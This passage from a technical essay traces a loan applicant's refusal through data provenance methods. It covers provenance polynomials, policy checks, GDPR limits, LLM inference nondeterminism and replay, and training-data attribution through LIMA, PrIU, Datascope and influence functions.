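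A more radical way to shrink provenance is to store a rule instead of the links. *Learning Lineage Constraints for Data Science Operations* (Zhao, 2025) proposes labels for common patterns, such as "each output row depends only on the input row with the same number". The 20 billion links of the debt query would become one statement that every debt depends on the whole owner column. The labels can also help developers catch errors. For example, rescaling a column to the range from 0 to 1 uses its smallest and largest values, so it does not work row by row. A developer who rescales before setting test data aside therefore lets information from the test data into training. The paper describes a planned system and has no measurements. The idea works best for regular operations, and a developer's own function may not follow any pattern.

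### Checking a rule without keeping provenance

Sometimes a company doesn't need to know where a result came from, only that it did not come from somewhere it shouldn't. Ana's lender could require that all the accounts in a debt total belong to one person. Summers wrote a program called Passant that builds such policies into the query:

1. It looks up which figures the policy needs, such as the number of different owners, and attaches starting values to the source rows.
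2. While the query runs, joins multiply these values and grouping adds them, as in a semiring.
3. At the end, it tests the condition, drops the extra column, and removes the row or cancels the query if the test fails.

For Ana, the query would return the debt of 13 and an owner count of 2, so the lender's system would withhold the total. This works only if the record of c2 still has its real owner's ID. If the matching program had overwritten that ID with Ana's, the test would count one owner and pass.

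Passant is fast because it never builds the polynomial. On DuckDB, one policy added less than 10% overhead to all but one of the TPC-H queries tested, and the average overhead across five database engines was about zero. Summers chose a simple policy that all the data met, because a policy that discards rows early would make the query faster. Passant can also combine many similar policies into one. If a million customers each set a minimum number of people that any result must draw on, it only has to check the highest minimum. This does not work for minimums that apply only when a result uses the customer's own data, and enforcing such rules can be NP-hard.

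An engine may compute t1·s1 + t1·s2 or the equivalent t1·(s1 + s2). A policy that counts names would count four in the first expression but three in the second, where the two terms share t1. Summers therefore defines policies on the expanded terms, which are the same in both cases. A redundant join, like the one in the carelessly written version of the flag query, would still add terms and could change a count.

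Passant handles only queries in which adding records never removes a result, so it cannot yet handle exemptions such as Ana's dispute. A more basic limit is that somebody must think of the question beforehand. If the lender had only checked that every account in a total was still open, c2 would have passed, and the lender would have had no stored provenance to examine when Ana complained.

### Keeping a sample

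A lender could also capture full provenance for only some of its decisions. A random sample works well for questions about the system as a whole. If the lender captures a random 1,000 of its 100,000 decisions and finds duplicate reports in 30 of those files, it can estimate that duplicates affect about 3% of all applicants, plus or minus roughly one percentage point.

A random sample is almost useless for an individual complaint, because Ana's decision would have a 1% chance of being in it. Capturing all refusals would include hers. But an auditor checking whether the lender treats similar people differently also needs approvals, so the lender would have to add a random sample of those.

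Sampling within one decision is riskier. If a system kept only one of the three combinations behind Ana's flag, chosen at random, it could still prove the flag was justified, but two times out of three the file would not include c2. With a total, leaving out any part means the numbers no longer add up.

### The cost in privacy

Storing inputs costs money, but a bigger problem is that they are often personal data. The provenance of Ana's refusal includes the balance and a missed payment of someone who never applied for the loan. Article 5 of the GDPR allows companies to keep only the personal data they need for their purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form only as long as they need it. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased, with an exception for data needed for legal claims. A lender that expects complaints can rely on this exception for some time, but probably not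 for every applicant indefinitely.

Recomputing provenance later requires keeping old versions of whole tables, including the records of people who have no dispute. Capturing it during the run keeps only the records that went into a decision, but spreads copies of them over many files, and each copy needs protection and possibly deletion.

A circuit can separate structure from contents. Since ProvSQL gives records random identifiers, the lender could erase the contents of c2 and still show that a second account, now deleted, was part of the debt. However, the formal sum c2⊗9 includes the balance, so the lender would have to remove that too. The circuit also remains personal data as long as somebody can connect the identifier to a person. Passant-style policies avoid most of the problem because the extra values disappear when the query ends. One of Summers's examples is a privacy rule that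 allows a result only if it draws on the receipts of at least two people.

The lender could also reduce the detail over time. It would keep all six records and the links between them for as long as Ana can contest the decision. After that, it might keep only the income of 30, the debt of 13, the three missed payments, the score, and the versions of the model and the rule. An auditor could then still replay the score and get 0.50, but could no longer find out that the debt included a stranger's account.

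## What happens to lineage at a learned model

The hope that lineage can reconstruct a decision like Ana's rests on an argument in three steps:

1. Engineers know which inputs the output of each step depends on.
2. Dependencies compose. If the refusal depends on the score and the score depends on the debt, an investigator can follow the chain back to the accounts.
3. Tracing back in this way ends at a small set of inputs that the investigator can make sense of.

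Anyone who has the complete lineage could then reconstruct the decision.

The argument works for the flag on Ana's name, which it traces to two accounts and three reports in data on 100,000 applicants. The scoring model is harder to trace because it is usually an opaque step, meaning the lender records its inputs and outputs but not what happens in between. *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* (2026) points out that provenance always stops at some level of detail, below which the computation is untraced. Database provenance can go deep because queries have a fixed algebraic structure, which the arithmetic of an arbitrary program lacks.

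### Knowing the dependencies and chaining them

At the scoring step, the lender's log lists Ana's income, her debt, her missed payments and version 7 of the model, and the formula uses nothing else. Even if nobody understood the model, the lender could assume that the score depends on everything in the log, as Amsterdamer and colleagues did for the car dealers' pricing function. This assumption may include inputs that didn't affect the score, but it misses none that did as long as the log is complete.

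*AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (Alnasir, 2026), a review of scientific workflows that contain learned models, lists what can affect a model's output besides its code: the weights (the numbers it learned), data preparation, the definitions of the input features, the random seeds and even the hardware. Recording all of these takes work, but a lender can do it, so the premise that dependencies are known can still hold.

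Dependencies can also still compose when one step is a learned model. If changing c2 alone can affect only the marked parts of the debt, and changing those parts can affect only the marked parts of the score, then changing c2 alone can affect only the marked parts of the score, however complicated the model is. This follows from the definition of dependency-correctness, but it does not hold for PROV's derivation edges.

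Chaining can also mark inputs that have no effect on the result. If one step subtracts the average income of all applicants from Ana's income and a later step adds it back, the chain links her result to every applicant's income, although the other applicants' incomes don't affect it.

### Tracing back from the score

Lineage stays small in a database because queries discard most of the data. The flag query excludes other people's accounts and accounts without a missed payment. The scoring formula, by contrast, adds every input to a weighted sum, whether the applicant is approved or refused.

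The lineage of Ana's 0.50 is therefore the model plus all six records in the lender's file on her. Somebody can read all six and might notice c2, so the lineage has some use. With a model that takes 300 inputs per applicant, the lineage would be all 300 inputs for Ana and the same 300 columns for the next applicant, whatever the outcome.

Nor does the graph show what a correction would do. As with the car dealers' bids, Lipstick's deletion method keeps the old score of 0.50 as long as any input remains. One could adopt a stricter convention and remove the score as soon as any input changes. Both conventions go wrong:

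| Deleted record | Flag | Score kept while any input remains | Score removed if any input changes | Model run again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m2, the duplicate | Stays | 0.50, refused | No score, no refusal | 0.57, refused |
| c2, which takes m3 out of the count | Stays | 0.50, refused | No score, no refusal | 0.77, not refused |

The lenient convention wrongly keeps a refusal, and the strict one wrongly drops a refusal. Amsterdamer and colleagues warn that the graph left after a deletion may not match any actual run. Ana's graph without c2, for example, contains a debt of 4, two missed payments and a score of 0.50, a combination that the lender's model cannot produce.

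A better rule for the score's node would not help, because the answer depends on numbers as well as on the graph's structure. If the threshold were 0.8 instead of 0.6, the graph would have the same nodes and edges, but the refusal would stand even without c2.

The lender could record what happens inside the model. This would add three multiplications and a few additions to the record for Ana's formula, but around a million multiplications per decision for a network with a million weights. The record would then be complete, but it would not bring an investigator any closer to a small set of inputs that makes sense. Lineage is supposed to provide such a set, and adding more detail takes it further from doing so.

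### Models that a query can express

Ana's model is simple enough to avoid the problem. Its z is a sum, and a database can compute a sum with provenance. If each contribution carries the annotation of the records behind it, z becomes

1⊗1.6 + a⊗0.6 + c1⊗(−0.4) + c2⊗(−0.9) + (c1·m1)⊗(−0.3) + (c1·m2)⊗(−0.3) + (c2·m3)⊗(−0.3).

The curve that turns z into p always rises, so p is below 0.6 exactly when z is below 0.405. The whole refusal, with a set to 1 in the flag, therefore has the provenance

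(c1·m1 + c1·m2 + c2·m3) · [z < 0.405],

with the formal sum in place of z. Setting c2 to 0 gives z = 1.2. The comparison is false and the refusal disappears. Setting m2 to 0 gives z = 0.3, and the refusal stays. Both answers are correct, and nobody had to run the model again. The lender only had to write the model as a query instead of calling a separate program.

The same approach works for a decision tree, a model that applies a series of tests such as "is the debt over 10?" to reach a result. A tree with 20 levels applies at most 20 tests to each applicant, so tracing back narrows down the inputs. But many commercial models add up the results of hundreds of trees. With 500 trees of this size, one score could depend on 10,000 tests. The provenance would still be exact, but too long for an applicant or judge to read.

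### Provenance for matrix calculations

Neural networks mostly multiply and add large tables of numbers, or matrices. Yan, Tannen and Ives (2016), in *Fine-grained Provenance for Linear Algebra Operators*, extended the formal sums to matrices by attaching a provenance polynomial to each one. Writing p∗A for a matrix A with the annotation p, the rule for multiplication is

(p₁∗A₁)(p₂∗A₂) = (p₁·p₂)∗(A₁A₂).

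Joint use is again written as a product. Ana's inputs, written as a list of income, debt and missed payments, are the sum of a∗(30, 0, 0), c1∗(0, 4, 0), c2∗(0, 9, 0) and three more terms for the reports. If the weights of version 7 of the model are annotated with v7, then c2 contributes (v7·c2)∗(−0.9) to z through the debt, so the model version appears in the provenance like any other record.

As *On matrices and K-relations* (2019) notes, annotations in this approach stand for whole matrices, not their entries, so an investigator cannot follow a single weight unless somebody first splits the matrix and annotates the pieces.

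The bigger limit comes from the nonlinear function that a network applies after the multiplication in each layer, such as the curve that turns Ana's z into p. Without these functions, any number of layers would be equivalent to one multiplication. But the provenance rules cover only addition and multiplication. According to *On matrices and K-relations*, allowing arbitrary functions on the entries makes it possible to express queries with negation. For example, a function that turns 0 into 1 and everything else into 0 acts as a "not". The guarantee for provenance polynomials covers only positive queries, so it no longer applies once arbitrary functions are allowed.

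In *PrIU*, Wu, Tannen and Davidson (2020) avoided this problem for one function by replacing its curve with short straight lines. They divided the range from −20 to 20 into a million equal pieces and treated the function as constant outside that range. They used this approximation to track data through a model's training, and proved that the error from the straight lines shrinks with the square of the length of the pieces.

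The lines are accurate for the data the model originally processed, but after a deletion the calculation may belong on a different line. For Ana's score, the line at z = 0 is roughly p = 0.5 + 0.25z. It gives 0.575 without m2, close to the true value of 0.574, but 0.80 without c2, where the true value is 0.77. Wu and colleagues found the same kind of error in training, and their bound on it grows with the share of the data removed.

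The error can be worse when the function has a kink. Suppose a model subtracts 0.2 for every thousand of debt above 10, and nothing below that. At a debt of 13, the penalty is 0.6 and the tangent line is 0.2 · debt − 2. If the lender deletes c2, the debt is 4 and the line gives a penalty of −1.2, a bonus, while the true penalty is 0. Neural networks often have many such kinks, and the only way to learn which ones a deletion crosses is to recalculate.

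### Treating a network's outputs as uncertain facts

Another repair leaves the network opaque but uses it for a smaller task. Suppose the bureaus send letters instead of data. A neural network reads the letters and outputs m1 with a probability of 0.9, m2 with 0.7 and m3 with 0.8, and the ordinary flag query then runs on these outputs.

Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2024), in *Semirings for Probabilistic and Neuro-Symbolic Logic Programming*, define a neural network's output as a neural fact, which consists of a statement, the name of the network and the network's inputs. The probability that the statement is true is whatever the network computes from those inputs. This probability serves as an annotation, and a semiring determines how annotations combine.

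Scallop is a programming language built on this idea. It lets programmers choose the semiring, as Li, Huang and Naik (2023), in *Scallop*, explain. One option takes the smaller value for joint use and the larger one for alternatives. The researchers call the results approximations, not true probabilities. An exact calculation goes through every possible world, meaning every combination of true and false reports, and adds up the probabilities of the worlds that contain the flag. If the accounts are certain and the reading errors are independent, only one of Ana's eight worlds has no flag, the one in which all three reports are false. Other options keep only the most likely derivations:

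| Method | Calculation | Probability of the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller and larger values | the largest of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Most likely derivation only | c1·m1 | 0.9 |
| Two most likely derivations | 1 − 0.1 · 0.2 | 0.98 |
| All possible worlds | 1 − 0.1 · 0.3 · 0.2 | 0.994 |

Independence is a strong assumption here, because m1 and m2 are two letters about the same late payment, and a network that misreads one may misread the other. However the errors are related, the flag is at least as likely as its most likely report, so its lowest possible probability is 0.9.

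The uncertainty matters more for the count. Assuming independence, the probability that Ana has three reported missed payments is 0.9 · 0.7 · 0.8 = 0.504, and the probability that she has exactly two is 0.398. The lender refuses her in both cases if her debt is 13, so the probability of refusal is about 0.90. A lender that accepts every report above 0.5 would store a count of 3, and an investigator would never learn that the count had a probability of only 0.504.

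Scallop can also handle exemptions. If a network gives an open dispute a probability of 0.2, Scallop keeps Ana's flag but lowers its value, in this case to the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. Ordinary subtraction would remove the flag altogether.

Li and colleagues designed the language to train networks on final results, not for audits. The query's provenance shows which readings to adjust. In their maze game, a network that only had to recognise the objects in each cell, while a program planned the route, reached the goal in 99.4% of tests after 50 practice games, compared with 84.9% after 50,000 games for a network that had to learn everything.

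*Lobster* (Biberstein, Devietti and colleagues, 2025) runs these calculations on graphics processors (GPUs), 5.3 times faster than Scallop on average across eight tasks. To save memory, it tracks at most one derivation per fact, the most likely one, which the researchers find sufficient for most practical applications. This can be good for training but bad for an investigation. For Ana, Lobster would keep c1 with m1 and drop c2 and m3, the two records that should not be in her file.

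None of these methods explains why the network gave m1 a probability of 0.9. They do make the network's reading easier to check, because somebody can compare the letter with the statement "missed payment on c1", which isn't possible with a number like 0.50. Somebody still has to check, because a network that learns only from final results may get the intermediate readings wrong. If it confused the letters for m1 and m2, the flag would still be right every time, so training would never correct the mistake. The repair also needs a model that outputs separate statements, and Ana's score is a single number.

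### What the lender must keep for a replay

The other repairs cover some models, or some parts of them. Running the model again on recorded inputs works for any model, as long as the lender has kept enough to do it. Alnasir argues that a record of which step followed which cannot explain why a workflow took one path and not another. For that, an investigator may need the following:

| What to keep | In Ana's case | What could go wrong without it |
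|---|---|---|
| Model version | The four numbers of version 7 | A retrained version may give a different score |
| Exact input | Income 30, debt 13, missed payments 3 | The current tables, with c2 already removed, give 0.77 |
| Preparation of the data | Amounts are in thousands | An income of 30,000 gives a score of almost exactly 1 |
| Settings for running the model | None for a simple formula; for a language model, the random seed, among others | Every run may produce a different text |
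| Decision rule | Refuse flagged applicants below 0.6 | Nobody can tell whether 0.50 was too low |

Engineers often pack software into a container, a file that includes a program and everything it needs to run. Alnasir warns that a container alone does not identify the weights or the random seed, and does not ensure that a GPU will return identical numbers. His review has no measurements of its own, but others have measured how much the numbers can vary.

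### Same input, different output

Drift hardly matters for Ana's formula. Computers round numbers, so two machines might compute scores for her that differ in the sixteenth decimal place, but this would change the outcome only for an applicant almost exactly on the threshold. Drift can matter more if the lender has a language model read the file and write an assessment. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different token early on can lead to a different assessment.

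Language models usually pick tokens partly at random. Setting the "temperature" to 0 makes them always pick the most likely token. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that sending a large open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

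Rounding causes the differences. Adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting the huge number gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost, but subtracting the huge number from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The order of additions therefore affects the result. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the consequences for four small open models across twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (the number of requests processed together). With the commonly used 16-bit numbers, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve. With more precise 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero. On a larger set of problems, it was 1.04 points with 16-bit numbers and 0.12 with 32-bit numbers.

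The problem is greatest when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one pair of runs, the model first gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second run, on a different setup, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the two texts differed from that point on.

Yuan and colleagues attribute changes in the order of additions to the GPU's many parallel threads, which may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation and calls it incomplete, because the same matrix multiplication on the same GPU gave exactly the same result every time. Its researchers say the main cause is that the server handles several users' requests in one batch. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, and it affects how the GPU divides up long sums.

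The second explanation would make provenance easier to record, because a server can log its batch sizes but nobody could realistically log the timing of thousands of threads. However, the assessment of Ana's file would then depend on how busy the server was, which no ordinary log of her case lists as an input. The premise that engineers know a step's dependencies would therefore still fail.

Engineers can also remove the dependence. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer varied with the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a test with a smaller model, the change slowed a job from 26 seconds to 42. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34.35% in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

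*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes from such results that exact reproduction is an engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit. It also describes LLM-42, a project that checks the output as the model writes it and redoes the parts that might vary, so the overhead falls mostly on the requests that need exact reproduction. A lender could then use exact replay for its credit decisions without slowing down its customer service chatbot.

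*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a fixed random seed makes the random choice of tokens repeatable but not the rounding, so a lender that uses a temperature above 0 needs both a fixed seed and repeatable rounding.

### How close a replay has to be

If the lender reruns the model and gets the same text, the calculation may still have differed. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compares token probabilities across repeated runs, which reveals variation even where the text does not change. That variation matters to a lender that uses the probability of the word "approve" as its score.

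A difference in the output text, however, may not matter. *LLM Output Drift* (2025), a paper on financial uses of language models, counts a change as factual drift if any number or cited source differs between runs. For every run, the researchers also save the software versions, a fingerprint of the model, and the model's settings. They accept deviations of up to 5% for database queries about profits and losses, in line with auditing practice. The same tolerance would be wrong for a credit score, because it would treat 0.59 and 0.61 as equal even if the lender refuses one applicant and accepts the other. A court would probably want to know how often the decision stays the same over many replays, which a lender can report as a percentage.

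The noise also makes changes to the model harder to detect. A provider may replace a hosted model with a cheaper, less precise version under the same name. *Beyond Reproducibility* notes that one known way to detect this is to compare outputs that should be identical. If those outputs vary from run to run anyway, a different answer in Ana's case may come from noise or from a different model, and the lender would need many runs to tell which.

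### When the model is gone

A lender that runs its own model can archive it. One that uses a provider's model over the internet usually cannot, and providers retire old models. After that, the lender can still bring back the stored result. Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, build their version of replay on this. Each step gets an identity, much as computed rows do in ProvSQL:

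k_v = h(σ_v, x_v, {k_u})

Here h is a function that turns data into a short fingerprint, σ_v is the specification of step v, x_v is a fingerprint of its inputs, and the k_u are the identities of the steps that feed into it. If the step's identity has not changed, the system returns the stored output without running the model. Otherwise, it reruns that step and everything that depends on it.

The researchers, who work for the company ThruWire, tested this on updates to policy memos written by a language model. When the update concerned an unrelated topic, their system left the final memo unchanged in every run, while systems that queried the model again rewrote it and often mixed in irrelevant material. This result is expected, because their system only had to return a stored file, but it is still useful to an investigator, who gets the text that the lender relied on.

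For Ana, the stored result would show that the score was 0.50 and which inputs it came from, but not whether the model could produce that score again. If the lender removed c2, the fingerprint of the inputs would change, and the system would have to call the model. If the provider had retired that model, the lender could only try a newer one, and a score of 0.77 from the newer model would not establish that the old one would have let her through.

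## From a prediction back to the training data

An investigator can replay version 7 of the lender's model to confirm that Ana's inputs give a score of 0.50. The replay does not show why the model subtracts 0.3 for each missed payment. The model learned that number from other people's loans, so anyone who wants to question it has to trace it back through training.

Training usually works by gradient descent. The program starts with arbitrary weights, compares the model's predictions with the outcomes of a small batch of past loans, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this with the next batch, starting from the updated weights, so by the end every weight depends on every loan. If the lender trained version 7 on 50,000 loans, the lineage of Ana's 0.50 contains her own six records and all 50,000 loans. Every other score from version 7, including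 those that led to approvals, has the same 50,000 loans in its lineage, so the lineage doesn't help an investigator decide which loans to examine first.

### Used in training, or responsible for the score

Lineage shows that the lender used a loan in training, but an investigator usually wants to know whether Ana's score would have been different without it. The standard measure is the leave-one-out effect, the change in the output after removing one example and retraining the model. Removing almost any one of the 50,000 training loans would probably change the −0.3 only in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

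A group of loans can affect a prediction even if no single loan does. Suppose the fault that duplicated Ana's late payment had also duplicated every late payment in the old loan files. Training would then split the effect of each real late payment between two reports, and learn −0.3 per report where clean data would give −0.6. Removing any one loan would not reveal this, and correcting only Ana's file would not fix it. Without m2, c2 and m3 she scores 0.82, but a model trained on clean data would give her 0.77. She passes both times, but an applicant closer to the threshold might pass with one model and fail with the other.

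Chance also plays a part, because training programs often start from random weights and shuffle the data. This hardly matters for a model as small as Ana's, since any long enough run ends at nearly the same four numbers. But Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that leave-one-out effects in neural networks are highly sensitive to this randomness. A change after retraining may therefore come from the missing example or from a different shuffle.

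### Logging every operation of a training run

A log that includes the random choices removes some of this uncertainty. Most tools record a training run as a single opaque step from data file to model. *LIMA* (Phani, Rath and Boehm, 2021) logs the operations inside that step. It is part of SystemDS, a system that runs machine learning programs. LIMA builds a graph with a node for every operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and edges to that operation's inputs. If an operation draws random numbers, LIMA also logs the seed. It can save the graph as a text file next to the model and later turn that file back into a program that repeats the same operations.

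Such a log can become very large. Phani and colleagues give the example of 10 million rows in batches of 32, with 1,000 operations per batch and 200 passes through the data. At 64 bytes per operation, the log would be 4 TB. But the operations are the same for every batch, so LIMA stores the pattern once and adds a single entry per batch, which reduces the log to 4 GB.

The time this takes depends on how much work each logged operation does. In a test with 2 million rows, plain logging slowed the program substantially with batches of two or eight rows, and moderately with batches of 32 or more. With the stored patterns, the slowdown was moderate with batches of two and negligible with batches of eight or more.

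The log can also save time. Developers often train a model many times with different settings, and some intermediate results are the same each time. LIMA looks up each operation's history before running it, and reuses the stored result if the history matches. One search over settings for a linear regression ran 12.4 times faster this way, but only 2.6 times faster when the program already trained several models in parallel. Training a neural network, which offers little to reuse, sped up by 15%. Nikolic, in *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2021 Paper*, reran the experiments and got similar numbers in all but one. Phani and Boehm, in *Lineage-based Reuse and Memory Management for Multi-backend ML Systems*, have since worked on reuse across ordinary processors, GPUs and clusters.

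The log is mainly useful to an investigator for comparing runs. Phani and colleagues describe a customer whose text classifier gave different results in production than in development. They spent nights looking for rounding errors before finding that the production software passed arguments incorrectly, so the program had fallen back on default settings. Comparing the logs from production and development would have shown this immediately.

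A rerun from the log may still differ slightly because of rounding, as with language models. The log also omits the conditions that determined which path the program took. LIMA treats the table of loans as one input, which is a more serious gap for Ana. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* counts LIMA among the more fine-grained approaches, which is right for the steps but not for the data. The lender could delete a loan from the table and repeat the logged steps, but it would have to redo the whole training run each time.

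### Updating a regression after a deletion

PrIU, the system in which Wu and colleagues replaced a curve with short straight lines, avoids most of that cost by annotating each training example. A model with one weight shows the idea. It predicts how many days late a borrower will pay by multiplying the number of missed payments, x, by a weight w. The lender has three past loans:

| Loan | Missed payments x | Days late y | x² | x·y |
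|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Sum | | | 6 | 15 |

The weight that minimizes the squared error is 15/6 = 2.5. To delete loan 3, the lender can subtract its row from the sums, which gives 10/5 = 2, without rereading the other loans.

Semirings have no division, so PrIU doesn't annotate this fraction. It annotates the steps of gradient descent, which lead to the same weight:

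w ← [(1 − ηλ)·I − (2η/B) · Σ pᵢ²∗(xᵢxᵢᵀ)] · w + (2η/B) · Σ pᵢ²∗(xᵢyᵢ)

pᵢ is the annotation of loan i, xᵢ its inputs and yᵢ its outcome. B is the number of loans in the batch, η the step size and λ the strength of a penalty that keeps weights small. I is the identity matrix, which leaves w unchanged. The annotation has an exponent of 2 because each loan enters the product twice. Setting pᵢ to 0 deletes loan i from every step, and B becomes the number of loans left.

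PrIU saves time by storing the sum of the xᵢxᵢᵀ for every batch during training. After a deletion, it subtracts the deleted loans' share and repeats the training steps. Wu and colleagues proved that the full annotated expression may never converge, even when the weights do. It does converge, on average, if the annotations ignore repeated use, so that p² counts as p. This simplification doesn't affect deletions, which depend only on whether a loan was in the training data.

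They compared PrIU with retraining on the remaining data:

| Model and data | Speed-up when deleting few records |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | Up to about 100 times |
| Logistic regression, 54 features | Up to about 23 times |
| Logistic regression, small images with 3,072 features | About 2.6 times |
| Logistic regression, 47,236 mostly empty features | 10% |

These times don't include the work of collecting the provenance during the original training, so the saving is greatest for someone who wants to try many deletions. The models were also nearly the same as retrained ones. Even with 20% of the records deleted, they predicted with the same accuracy, and in one model with 58 weights only two small ones had changed sign. Ana's lender could use PrIU because its model is a logistic regression, but the method doesn't extend to neural networks.

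### From training examples to source records

PrIU starts from the finished training table, but errors often enter earlier, in the source tables. Datascope covers the preparation steps too. Karlaš, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines*, give every training example a provenance polynomial over the source records, and allow three kinds of preparation:

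| Preparation | In the lender's case | Polynomial of each example |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Each loan becomes one example | l1 |
| Fork | The software makes several altered copies of a loan | l1 for every copy |
| One-to-many join | The software adds data about the borrower's region | l1·r |

The polynomials show which examples would remain after any deletion. The system then measures each source record's importance by its Shapley value, which comes from game theory. If u(D) is the quality of a model that someone trains only on the records in D, and there are n records in total, the Shapley value of record t is

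φ(t) = (1/n) · Σ [u(D with t) − u(D)] / C(n−1, |D|),

where the sum runs over all sets D without t, and C(n−1, |D|) is the number of such sets that have the same size as D. In words, it is the average improvement from adding t, with every size of D counting equally.

Suppose the lender tests its model on Ben, who repaid his loan. There are two old loans. The more similar one, l1, needs the regional record r, and its label wrongly says "defaulted". The label of l2 correctly says "repaid", and l2 needs no other record. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar example, does the following:

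| Source records present | Prediction for Ben | u |
|---|---|---|
| None, l1 alone or r alone | None | 0 |
| l1 and r | Defaulted | 0 |
| l2, alone or with one of l1 and r | Repaid | 1 |
| All three | Defaulted | 0 |

Adding l2 helps unless l1 and r are both already present, so its Shapley value is 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/3. Both l1 and r get −1/3, because each does harm only when it completes the pair. The leave-one-out effect is less informative here. It is −1 for l1 and r but 0 for l2, because deleting the only good loan leaves the prediction as wrong as before. Neither measure can distinguish l1 from r, although only l1 has a wrong label. Distinguishing them would require other loans that use r and do well.

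With 1,000 records, a direct calculation would require training models on around 10³⁰⁰ sets. Datascope avoids this by replacing the lender's model with a nearest-neighbour classifier. With a map preparation and one neighbour, a loan determines Ben's label in exactly those sets that contain it and none of the more similar loans. A standard formula counts these sets without listing them. The total time then grows only slightly faster than the number of records N. With several neighbours, it grows with N², or with N⁴ if the preparation includes a one-to-many join.

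Many preparation steps also use a value computed from the whole table, such as an average for rescaling. Datascope keeps the original value no matter which records it deletes. With this second approximation, most of the 500,000 real pipelines that the team examined at Microsoft fit the map or fork pattern.

Karlaš, Dao and colleagues tested the values on data repair in *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over Machine Learning Pipelines* (2024). They typically gave half the training examples wrong labels, then corrected labels starting with the least valuable examples. They compared Datascope with a sampling method that retrains the real model on random subsets. On US census data, Datascope took 1.5 seconds, while sampling took 55 seconds for 10 rounds and 611 seconds for 100. Both methods' corrections improved the model about equally. In the 2022 tests, the speed-up reached 10,000 times.

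The same method can rank records by their effect on fairness between groups, which might matter more to a credit regulator than accuracy. This worked best when the system recalculated all the values after each round of repairs, which only the fast version could do in a practical amount of time.

The values are quick to compute because they are calculated for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which is not the model the lender uses. In that classifier, l1 alone decides Ben's label, while in a logistic regression it would shift all four weights a little. Karlaš and colleagues expect the substitution to fail for models that depend strongly on global properties such as the balance of the population, and recommend sampling in such cases. Their experiments show that the values are useful for finding wrong labels across a dataset, but not that they explain any single score.

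Another limit is that the polynomials cover only queries without aggregation, and the team assumes that any totals in the data have already been computed. If a stranger's account had been included by mistake in a past borrower's total debt, as happened with Ana's, Datascope could lead an investigator to that borrower's row but not to the account.

### Influence functions

For large neural networks, most research uses influence functions, which estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. Sindlinger and colleagues write the influence of a training example z on an output z′ as

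I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z).

L is the model's error. ∇L(z) measures how strongly training on example z pushes each weight, and ∇L(z′) measures how much the error on z′ changes when each weight changes. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the error over all the training data rises when the weights move from their trained values.

In the model with one weight, loan 3 pulls w upwards with a strength of 2.5 (its error of 2.5 days times one missed payment), and H is 6. Deleting the loan is therefore estimated to lower w by 2.5/6, from 2.5 to 2.08. The correct value is 2. If the lender deletes loans 2 and 3 together, their pulls almost cancel out and the estimate is 2.42, but the correct value is still 2. Both estimates are wrong because H still includes the deleted loans. Wu and colleagues saw this inaccuracy on real data. Influence functions, extended to groups of records, were up to ten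 times faster than PrIU, but the resulting models were clearly less accurate.

The formula also assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the error, where any change in the weights would increase it. Neural network training rarely reaches such a point. The usual mathematical fixes make the formula work again, but according to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), the result approximates the proximal Bregman response instead of the effect of retraining. A model with a billion weights would also need an H with 10¹⁸ entries, so every practical method simplifies it. Researchers often scale the pulls of all examples to the same length too, which helps with ranking examples, but the score then no longer estimates the size of an effect.

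So the guarantees differ a good deal:

| Method | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA | A rerun gives the same weights, apart from rounding | The input files and the software have not changed |
| PrIU | The weights stay within a proven distance of those from retraining | Linear or logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights; the bound is useful only for small deletions |
| Datascope | Exact Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour classifier | One of the three kinds of preparation, with averages fixed; a quality measure that adds up over test cases |
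| Influence functions | A first approximation to the leave-one-out effect | A true minimum and an exact H |

### Testing the estimates on language models

Since large language models do not meet the conditions in the last row, researchers have to test the estimates. Sindlinger and colleagues chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and trained one model with the sentences that contained it and one without, to make sure the model had learned the property from those sentences. Then they checked whether influence functions ranked the sentences highly. The models were small, trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion words or word parts. The sentences with high scores were relevant on average but did not always contain the property, and the results varied with the property and the method. For larger models, they cite a study of systems with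 7 and 35 billion parameters, where the documents that supported a fact were among the 500 highest-ranked in only 30–55% of cases.

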